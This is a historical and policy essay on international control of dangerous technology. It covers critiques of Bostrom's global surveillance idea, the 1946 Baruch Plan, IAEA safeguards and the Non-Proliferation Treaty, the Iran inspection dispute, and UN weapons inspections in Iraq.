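Some defenders of Enlightenment values, by which they mean political liberty and technological progress together, doubt that global surveillance would make people safer. They argue that free societies invent antidotes as well as dangers. Cheap vaccines or good protective equipment might protect people against an engineered virus, and faster progress would shorten the time between the threat and the remedy. A surveillance state would slow this protective work along with dangerous research, and the harm from that delay should be counted when judging whether surveillance makes people safer. Such a state would also have its own reasons to kill dissidents, to suppress inventions that might create new centres of power, and to develop the most dangerous weapons for itself.

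One reply is that this overstates Bostrom's position, since he analyses the Panopticon but does not recommend it all things considered. The correction is fair, though the wording of his own summary makes the misreading easy. Another reply is that antidotes take time to deploy. People have to make a vaccine and distribute it almost everywhere, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Bostrom also stipulates that a black ball devastates civilization by default, so an invention with a ready antidote would not count as one. This stipulation protects the hypothesis from the objection but makes it harder to apply, because nobody can tell in advance whether a given technology will have an antidote.

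The objection about motives is harder to answer. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the solution to a first-strike problem "trivial", because the authority could simply forbid it. But an authority with the power to solve a problem might not want to. Many national governments could stop paying wasteful farm subsidies but continue because the recipients are organised and the taxpayers are not. A global authority built on similar lines would face similar pressures, with the cost spread over more people. Bostrom concedes that distant institutions may drift away from the public interest, but he offers no mechanism that would keep this one focused on preventing catastrophe.

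The investor Peter Thiel goes further than any of these critics. In 2025 and 2026 he argued that fear of catastrophe would bring a one-world state to power, and that this state would then stop science. He puts the argument in religious terms, with the Antichrist as the state's ruler. One objection is that his business interests favour his conclusion. He has invested in AI companies, which would gain from lighter regulation, and he co-founded Palantir, which makes the kind of data-analysis software a surveillance state would want to buy. These interests are a reason to examine his argument closely, but they don't refute it, and Caplan made a similar argument to its first half in 2008, without the theology.

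The prediction about science doesn't fit Bostrom's version of world order, which is meant to make it safe for research to continue. The prediction about fear has a poor record so far. People on both sides of the Cold War lived for decades with a threat of nuclear annihilation that both governments accepted was real. As Bostrom observes, the governments agreed only to limited disarmament and kept their weapons under national control.

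## The Baruch Plan of 1946

For a few months in 1946 the United States formally offered to give up national control of atomic weapons. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his delegate, presented the offer at the United Nations in June. It would have created an international monopoly over the most dangerous work in atomic energy, and no great power has formally proposed a stronger form of control. The Soviet Union would not accept it, so nobody can study how such a monopoly would have worked. But the plan's designers explained their reasoning at length, and the negotiations that followed are documented in detail.

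### Why inspection would not be enough

The reasoning behind the plan came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, and mainly from its five consultants. They included David Lilienthal, who chaired a large public power company, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

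The consultants first considered a treaty against atomic bombs, enforced by inspectors, and unanimously concluded that it offered no prospect of security. Producing atomic energy for power and for bombs requires mostly the same steps, so inspectors would spend their time in lawful plants, trying to detect any intention to make bombs. They would need to know as much as the operators, but a force that only policed would soon fall behind the science and be unable to search for factories that worked on principles it had never heard of.

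The human difficulties seemed even worse. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, technologists and probably students were working. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to resent this as much as anybody. They also doubted that able people would want such a dreary job. And if each country suspected its neighbours of cheating, the suspicion itself would give it a reason to cheat. So the surveillance charge against atomic inspection came first from people who wanted international control. (The International Atomic Energy Agency now inspects plants that states own, which is close to the arrangement they rejected.)

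### Ownership in place of policing

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It would also do all research on atomic explosives. States and firms could do all other atomic work, some of it under licence.

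The scheme depended on controlling uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful for bombs only to someone who already has uranium. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Inspectors then don't have to find out what each load of ore is for, as they would if states could mine it for peaceful purposes. A secret bomb programme would need a series of forbidden installations, and hiding all of them would be very hard. Barnard and colleagues therefore expected to need large-scale inspection only for raw materials.

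A state could still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and the Authority would have at most a token guard to stop it. The report therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a state that seized its share would alert the others without gaining a lead over them. Somin's objection that nobody can leave a world government has less force here, because the designers planned for a member leaving and tried to make its departure survivable for the others.

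A weaker part of the design was "denaturing", mixing reactor fuel with another isotope so that it could produce power but not readily explode. According to the report, a skilled state could reverse this with a large effort. Doubts appeared within weeks, and General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, convened its leading scientists to consider how much safety denaturing gave (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, press release, 9 April 1946). In their study of the negotiations, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the idea highly speculative and conclude that history has not borne it out.

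### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

On 14 June Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, told the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose between world peace and world destruction. He kept the Authority but, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, left mining and refining to private industry. This gave up part of the report's main advantage, because private uranium mines would again be lawful and somebody would have to check where the ore went.

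Baruch also demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and insisted that the permanent members of the Security Council give up their veto over it. Time's *International* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, thought it pointless because, if a great power broke the treaty, the real sanction would be war, and the others could go to war without a vote. But Baruch had told the American public that the clause was vital, which left him little room to drop it.

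The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a draft treaty that reversed the order of steps. States would ban atomic weapons at once, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that June. Each state would punish violators within its own borders. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports that the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, responded by listing earlier weapons bans that had failed. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that in July Gromyko said the Security Council could impose sanctions too, but that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated. He also insisted on keeping the veto, so the Council could not have punished the Soviet Union without Soviet consent.

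| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority runs them | Private firms run them | States keep them |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| First step | Control of raw materials | A survey of raw materials | A ban on the weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a later stage, with no date | Production stops once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months |
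| Punishment | Other states respond, alone or together | Severe, with no veto | National courts, and sanctions subject to a veto |

### Whether the stages would have fixed the American monopoly

Once fully in place, the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme would have ended the American monopoly, since no nation would legally own atomic weapons, their ingredients or the plants that make them. The difficulty was the transition. Baruch said that bomb production would stop after the controls were in "effective operation" and the punishments were settled, as Evatt cabled to the Australian government in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. The earlier Acheson-Lilienthal report set no date either. It assured American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the effort collapsed halfway.

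Wallace compared the bargaining to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could take the survey results and lose little by then abandoning the process. Removing the formal veto would therefore have affected all five permanent members but left the United States with this more useful one.

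Wallace's objection also applies to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which its admirers often treat as the fair version. The report also put raw materials first, for the sound technical reason that the Authority couldn't detect illegal mines until it knew where the uranium was. But this order also favoured the United States, and the Soviet government had no way to tell whether technical need or American advantage had decided it.

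If the transition had stalled, the result would have been close to entrenchment. The Soviet Union could have expelled the surveyors, but it couldn't have taken back what they had learned. Gromyko's proposed sequence had the opposite fault, because the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, although military planners that January had assumed they could use 196. Destroying the bombs would have left in place the American plants and trained engineers, which were much more valuable.

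### What the authority would have watched

The Authority's geologists would have had the right to resurvey any region when new knowledge made it worthwhile. Its staff could have entered licensed reactors under the terms of the fuel lease. For a suspected secret site elsewhere, Barnard and colleagues suggested that the Authority present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the state to admit inspectors. This procedure resembles a search warrant and would have protected private persons better than stationing 300 inspectors in every enrichment plant.

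But the report also made help hard to distinguish from inspection. Scientists from the Authority would visit research laboratories "in the dual role of research workers and inspectors", and engineers would advise power stations while checking them. The consultants saw it as an advantage that some of this would hardly look like inspection, but a suspicious host could reasonably have taken it as evidence of spying.

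Identical inspection rights would also have burdened the Soviet Union far more than the United States, because the Soviet Union was more closed. In August 1945 the Americans published an official account of their bomb project, which the Soviet secret police had translated and printed in 30,000 copies. The Soviet Union had released nothing comparable, and Stalin opposed foreign missions on its territory. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side also shows it where the other is weak. They find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have satisfied Washington without seeming a mortal threat to Moscow.

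### Research under a monopoly

Because the Authority never operated, it prevented no research, and any stagnation it might have caused has to be inferred from the plan. On paper, the losses look small. Laboratories would have been free to use radioactive tracers, which the consultants valued for medicine and biology, and could have built small research reactors once the Authority had approved the design and leased them the fuel. Only research on explosives would have been closed to them.

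Power generation would have been more restricted. For every kilowatt from a "safe" reactor, the Authority's own plants would have had to generate about one more while making the fuel, so its monopoly would have covered roughly half of all atomic power. Private power reactors would also have had to wait several years for enough fuel. These estimates assumed that denaturing worked. Without it, the Authority would have had to supervise the "safe" reactors much more closely or take them over. Most power reactors built since make plutonium as they run, so the report's criteria, read strictly, might have classed them as dangerous.

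The Authority would have been the only supplier of fuel, the judge of which designs were safe and a developer of reactors, so it could have held back a promising rival design simply by calling it dangerous. Barnard and colleagues saw the danger of concentrating power and urged that the Authority take over no more than security required. A laboratory that the Authority turned down would have needed a separate body to hear its appeal.

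The realistic alternative was national secrecy, which also harmed science. In 1945 a committee of the bomb project's leading scientists had recommended publishing a large body of its findings, and Barnard and colleagues thought that continued secrecy could damage American research. Their plan would eventually have ended secrecy about atomic energy. A physicist outside the American programme might well have had more freedom under the plan's monopoly.

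### Who agreed, and how sincerely

On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's main principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto. The ten votes meant little without Soviet support, because the Soviet bomb programme was the one the plan most needed to cover.

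American opinion was divided as well. In polls from the autumn of 1945, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought other countries would soon have it anyway. 17 percent favoured control through the Security Council, while 67 percent wanted the main powers to agree never to use atomic bombs. Such an agreement is closer to the ban Gromyko proposed than to the international authority Baruch proposed, though the polls predate both plans.

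Zaidi and Dafoe find that the drafters of the Acheson-Lilienthal report sincerely believed in it, but that many powerful supporters did not care much whether it succeeded. Baruch and his team preferred no deal to one that required real concessions. By mid-1946 the administration had lost hope of a deal and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government was also negotiating for propaganda, and hoped to learn about the American programme.

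Secrecy distorted the American side's view of what it was giving up. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Few people could check his reasoning, because it rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and secrecy rules had stifled scientists who disagreed. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, so the American monopoly had only three years left when the plan was proposed and was worth much less as a concession than Groves's estimate implied.

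The policymaking was also muddled. Secretary of State Byrnes had set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy out of Congress's hands. Truman then chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, and gave him power to make policy. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and picked advisers who knew little about atomic energy. His vanity was one reason the plan changed between March and June.

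### Whether a fairer plan could have passed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy, but the evidence from both capitals supports the same conclusion.

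Critics such as Wallace gave good reasons to think that Baruch made a hard task harder. A fairer offer might have dropped the veto clause and had the United States stop making bombs on the day the surveyors entered the Soviet Union. But although the critics showed that the plan had avoidable faults, they did not show that Stalin would have signed a better one. A later version dealt with some of the complaints. According to a speaker in the United Nations General Assembly, the Commission would have declared when each agreed stage ended and treated all countries alike. That version also failed, but relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were by then so bad that its failure is weak evidence about what was possible in 1946.

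The evidence therefore suggests that no plan could have passed in 1946. A fairer offer would still have been worth making, because Stalin could reject Baruch's terms without revealing whether he objected to those terms or to any control at all. His refusal of a proposal that exposed both sides equally would have been much more informative. The failure also does not show that international ownership is unworkable in general, which matters for later schemes built on the same idea, such as proposals to pool AI chips. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that two powers with roughly equal forces might have found it easier to identify a symmetrical bargain. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so any order of steps was bound to favour one side.

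## Nuclear safeguards and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments kept their own nuclear plants and settled for inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, carries out the inspections and promotes the spread of civilian nuclear technology. Most of its inspections now stem from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the agency inspect all their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament from the states that have nuclear weapons. Some researchers, such as Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treat the agency and the treaty as a model for AI.

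### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Safeguards resemble a financial audit. A government first declares what nuclear material it has and where, and gives the agency the design of each plant, so that inspectors know where material enters, leaves or could go missing. The plant's operator then records every movement. Periodically, usually once a year, the operator measures everything on the site, and inspectors compare the result with the books:

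material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For whole fuel rods, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero. Plants that handle powders and liquids never get zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. The International Atomic Energy Agency judges the difference against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth, so accounting alone can't show that nobody took any.

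Seals and cameras help fill this gap. A broken seal shows that someone opened a container, and a camera over a fuel pool records whether anyone lifted something out. As long as both are intact, inspectors don't have to remeasure everything at each visit. During a visit they count items, check seals, take radiation readings and send samples to a laboratory. How often they visit depends on how quickly the material could become a weapon. For highly enriched uranium, the agency's goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran.

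Environmental sampling can reveal undeclared activities. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual dust particles. If a plant supposedly makes only reactor fuel, a particle of highly enriched uranium means somebody did other work there or brought in contaminated equipment.

### What Iraq had hidden

Until the 1990s, the agency mostly checked declared material against records of where it was kept. Iraq belonged to the treaty and passed these checks. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that it had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at a research centre that the agency regularly visited, but in buildings that were not on the inspectors' list.

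In 1997 the agency's board approved a model text, the Additional Protocol, to close this gap. A state that accepts it also declares its uranium mines, its factories that make centrifuge parts, and its fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or with as little as two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They may also take environmental samples elsewhere. The state can use managed access to protect commercial secrets.

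The Additional Protocol is voluntary. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had one in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, told the IAEA's board that the EU regards the agreement and the protocol together as the current standard for verification. Some states without nuclear weapons reply that they should not take on new duties while the armed states keep their arsenals.

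The agency can conclude much more about states that have a protocol. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual statement, gives the results for 2025. Of the 138 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, the agency concluded for 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For the other 63, it could vouch only for declared material because it was still assessing whether anything was undeclared. It could also vouch only for declared material in 32 states without a protocol. It reached no conclusion for 11 states with little or no nuclear activity, because an old exemption suspends its right to inspect them.

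### Material, sites and people

The IAEA's safeguards system is small. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks, which according to Sada El-Balad covered more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. It also kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to verification, out of an operating budget of €436.1 million. Bostrom's Panopticon, at his assumed price, would cost more than five thousand times as much as verification.

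Nuclear safeguards intrude little on private life because inspectors track uranium and plutonium. Their cameras face storage rooms and fuel pools, and although plant workers appear in the pictures, the International Atomic Energy Agency has no reason to monitor them outside work. It has no mandate to read private messages or track ordinary citizens' purchases. A text on Iran in a 2026 collection from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies also calls for the agency to respect "the rights of individuals" and protect commercial secrets.

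Among safeguards measures, the Additional Protocol comes closest to monitoring private persons, because it requires governments to report some research by firms and universities that have no nuclear material. This affects a few specialists, and the agency uses the information to check compliance with the rule it is responsible for verifying. On the definition used here, routine safeguards are therefore verification rather than surveillance.

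States may still resent how the agency distributes its attention. Its analysts work out each route by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, and how long each would take. Routes of two years or less count as "near term", and the agency inspects the short ones more. The agency says this differentiates between states without discriminating, because the method is the same for all. Even so, a country will attract more checks simply for having a capable nuclear industry.

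### Five states and everybody else

The agency applies the method most heavily to states that promised to have no weapons. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which permanently limits the group to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India first tested in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the five nuclear-weapon states choose which of their plants to offer for inspection and may withdraw material from it.

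In return, the non-nuclear states received Article VI, in which every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline and provides for no inspectors. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the duty includes bringing the negotiations to a conclusion, but its opinion was not binding. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly through American and Russian cuts, but none of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states has come close to giving up its weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals expired in February 2026.

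For its first 25 years, the treaty gave states without nuclear weapons some leverage, because it would end unless a majority renewed it. They could have renewed it for a fixed term and made the next renewal depend on progress in disarmament. Instead, the 1995 conference extended it indefinitely, without a vote, so these states can no longer threaten to let it lapse, though they can still complain at every review. In exchange for the extension, they obtained a stronger review every five years, a list of disarmament principles, and a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, a goal that has not been met.

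The Non-Proliferation Treaty is nearly impossible to amend. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board at the time, and it then binds only the states that ratify it. No amendment has passed. In 2017 a large group of states without nuclear weapons wrote a separate treaty banning them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

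The agency's own board is less lopsided. It has 35 seats, and the outgoing board normally fills 13 of them with the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The General Conference of all members elects the rest. In practice the five hold designated seats, but so do Japan, Germany and Canada, and even India, which never signed the treaty. No board member has a veto. In September 2026 Russia and China opposed a resolution on Iran and lost by 23 votes to 3. But the board can only refer such a case to the Security Council, where they can block any action. Reform is slow here too, since a 1999 amendment to enlarge the board to 43 seats still lacks the necessary ratifications.

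Leaving the treaty is easier than revising it. A state may withdraw on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can only stay ready to return to the country, an aim listed in its *Safeguards in 2025*. The exit clause keeps the treaty from being fully entrenched, although North Korea has faced years of sanctions for using it. The clause is also dangerous because a member can build up its nuclear industry with foreign help and then leave.

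### Why most members stay

Unequal rules can still benefit the states with fewer rights. A country without nuclear weapons gains a great deal if its neighbour has none either, and it could not easily verify that alone. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Nine have them today. In an address for the agency, reposted by Energy Jobline (2025), the speaker asks listeners to imagine a world with 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries and warns that some members in good standing are now openly discussing whether to acquire weapons.

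The treaty doesn't account for the whole difference. Many governments never wanted a bomb, and others relied on an American promise to defend them. South Africa dismantled its few weapons, mostly for domestic and regional reasons, before joining in 1991. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil and joined in 1994, but Russia's later invasion weakens the case for that bargain. Still, inspections make restraint easier to keep up because they give each government some evidence that its rivals are restrained too.

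The five recognised nuclear powers had their weapons before the treaty existed and would presumably keep them if it collapsed, so the treaty did not create the inequality between them and other states. It gave their position a legal status that others can't obtain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. On this account, the great powers' common interest started the bargain, and the unarmed states then saw enough benefit in it to stay.

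By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the regime does reasonably well on comparative benefit, since no better arrangement is readily available. It does badly on integrity, because its most powerful members have treated one of its central promises as optional. It also gives outsiders no workable way to revise its terms. These faults are reasons to press for reform, but in 1995 the states without nuclear weapons gave up much of their leverage to do so.

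### Iran and the bombed sites

Iran is the hardest current test of the system. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, reported that three undeclared locations had been part of a structured nuclear programme that Iran hid until the early 2000s. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, as Reuters recalled in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, published in The Straits Times. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

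The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. Iran then suspended cooperation under a new law, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). In a longer complaint, which appears in Mehr News Agency's *ايران*, Iran's mission in Vienna accuses the agency of yielding to political pressure and reopening questions that the two sides had settled. The mission also says Grossi ignored advance warnings of an attack and made public remarks that hostile governments could exploit.

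The complaint about condemnation has some merit. Iran had let inspectors into these plants, and two states with nuclear weapons then bombed them. (Israel has never confirmed that it has any.) The IAEA (2026) notes that Grossi reminded the board on 13 June of resolutions by the agency's members that treat an attack on peaceful nuclear plants as a violation of international law, but he did not issue the condemnation that Iran wanted. The accusation of political bias is harder to judge. The votes on Iran are certainly political, since governments cast them, but that does not make the technical findings false, and the uranium traces that the agency had spent years investigating are physical evidence.

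For a few months a compromise seemed possible. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement on procedures in Cairo in September 2025. In November, Grossi told the board that inspectors had returned to almost all the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). Iran says that European pressure and another critical resolution ended the arrangement. In February 2026 a new war stopped all inspection in the country, and the only later visits were to the Bushehr power station.

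On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time since 2006. The 2006 referral led to several rounds of sanctions, but action is unlikely this time because Russia and China object, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador told the board that safe access to the damaged sites was materially impossible. President Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

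The main worry is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. At that level it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or just over ten significant quantities. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the uranium remain at one site, but it has not been able to check. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency, in its report of 13 November, said it could not rule out the diversion of declared material. The agency aims to detect such a loss within a month, but by then it had gone more than sixteen months without access. Grossi had told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants.

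Two days after the November report, Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out access until the war was over and Iran's conditions were met. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he also said the request for inspections was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. This accusation of surveillance is plausible even if the inspectors are honest. A report on which centrifuges survived would show the board what remains of Iran's programme, but it would also show the United States, which sits on the board, what its bombs had missed. The accusation is weaker than the charge United Nations inspectors in Iraq faced in the 1990s, that they worked for a foreign military. But it identifies a real gap in the rules, because safeguards rest on the assumption that nobody will bomb the places inspectors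 describe.

At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in the spring of 2026, the final draft did not explicitly mention Iran in its passage on attacks on nuclear facilities, according to the blog Soldier of the Pen (2026). Its author also regrets that the draft did not call for action on how to carry out safeguards in a conflict zone. Other governments may compare Iran, which admitted inspectors and was attacked, with North Korea, which expelled them and built a bomb. That comparison leaves out Iran's earlier concealment of nuclear activities, but it could still make governments less willing to accept inspections.

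### Whether control held back nuclear power

Nuclear plants supplied about 17 percent of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and supply about 9 percent now. Critics sometimes treat this decline as the worst effect of international control, since reactors emit very little carbon dioxide. To blame the treaty, however, they would have to separate its effects from those of national licensing, expensive construction and public fear.

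International safeguards are cheap relative to the value of the electricity that reactors produce. The world's reactors generate roughly 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, so the agency's verification budget comes to about six euro cents per megawatt-hour, while wholesale electricity often costs €50 or more. The six cents exclude what governments and operators spend on their own accounting, but even if the full cost were ten times higher, it would be around 60 cents, or little more than 1 percent of the price.

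| Burden | Example | Size | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| International safeguards | The agency's verification budget for 2026 | €171.4 million for the whole world | Member states |
| National licensing | Application for approval of NuScale's small reactor in the United States | Over $500 million, by the company's account | The national regulator |
| Construction | Two reactors at Vogtle, in the American state of Georgia | From about $14 billion to over $30 billion, and seven years late | Owners, builders and lenders |
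| Public opposition | Zwentendorf, Austria | A finished plant that never opened, after 50.5 percent voted against it in 1978 | Voters |

The three larger burdens overlap. A regulator that demands a design change halfway through construction also raises the building cost, and it may be responding to public fear. Economists disagree about how much of the American cost increase came from regulation and how much from poor management or inexperience. But all of these decisions were domestic, and the same governments could have made most of them without a treaty.

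A comparison between countries suggests that safeguards were not the main obstacle to nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects only selected plants in nuclear-weapon states such as the United States, yet American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978. South Korea accepts inspection of all its nuclear material and gets about 30 percent of its electricity from reactors. The United Arab Emirates also accepts full inspection, and gave up enrichment and reprocessing in an agreement with the United States. It has since opened four large reactors, which supply about a quarter of its electricity.

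New reactor designs may raise the cost of safeguards because their fuel is harder to count than fuel rods. A molten salt reactor may have liquid fuel, and a pebble bed reactor uses thousands of small balls. The agency is working with designers to plan for inspection before the plants are built, which should be cheaper than adding cameras and measuring points afterwards. DevelopmentAid reports that 31 countries now support tripling nuclear capacity by 2050, so demand for inspection may also rise, while the agency's budget has no nominal growth.

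Critics have a stronger case against the export controls that grew up around the treaty. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main suppliers then restricted sales, and for three decades India had little access to foreign reactors and fuel. By the 2000s, its power stations were running well below capacity because they were short of uranium. In 2008 the suppliers made an exception under which India opened its civilian reactors to inspection and kept its military ones closed. If that narrower rule was good enough in 2008, the earlier controls deprived India of some electricity unnecessarily. But the exception also gave a country outside the treaty much of the trade that others had obtained by renouncing the bomb.

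## UN weapons inspectors in Iraq and the charge of spying

Iran's complaint that inspectors' findings could help its enemies has a precedent in Iraq, where American intelligence used a United Nations inspectorate in the 1990s. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) after the Gulf War of 1991 to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM did much of what the Council had asked. It relied on a few governments for staff, equipment and secret information, and in 1999 the United States admitted keeping some of what it had overheard with UNSCOM's help.

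### Access to any place at any time

UN Security Council resolution 687 (1991) required Iraq to accept the destruction of all its chemical and biological weapons and of ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM would inspect the sites Iraq declared and any others UNSCOM chose. An exchange of letters in May 1991 allowed inspectors to enter any location without notice, copy records, interview people, take photographs from the air and send samples abroad. The *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, describes these powers in detail. No treaty on chemical or biological weapons had inspectors at the time, so UNSCOM had to invent most of its procedures as it went along. From 1993 it set up remote cameras, which eventually covered more than 300 arms and research sites.

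The Council gave UNSCOM these powers but no regular budget. Until late 1996 it relied on frozen Iraqi assets and gifts from governments, which also lent it aircraft, laboratories and experts. In 1998 its headquarters had just over 60 staff, of whom more than 40 were on loan from governments that generally kept paying their salaries. UNMOVIC concedes that it was sometimes hard to show that these people answered only to the Commission.

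### What the inspectors found

By March 1998, UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, 38,537 filled or empty chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent (UNSCOM, 1998). It had also destroyed Al Hakam, Iraq's main factory for biological weapons.

Iraq at first presented Al Hakam as a civilian plant for products such as vaccines and single-cell protein. Samples that inspectors took there in September 1991 tested negative. On later visits they noticed air defences and bunker-like buildings but found no proof. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) explains that purchasing records finally provided effective pressure. Iraq had imported large quantities of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, and could not account for them. In July 1995 it admitted having made biological agents at Al Hakam. The head of its military industries defected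 the next month, and Iraq then admitted using two more civilian sites. One was a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant that inspectors had visited for four years and judged legitimate.

UNMOVIC also credits monitoring with preventing Iraq from rebuilding its forbidden programmes while inspectors were present. UNMOVIC had an interest in saying so, but independent evidence supports much of the claim. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led team searched Iraq and concluded that the country had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks after the Gulf War. Iraq developed a missile that exceeded the limit, but only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were there.

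### Why inspectors needed intelligence agencies

A few dozen inspectors can't search a country the size of Iraq without knowing where to look. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992), reposted by the Wisconsin Project, observed that the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence, such as a satellite photograph or a tip from a defector. Iraq's own declarations were unreliable. According to a chart by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq declared 48 operational missiles in 1991 and kept another 85.

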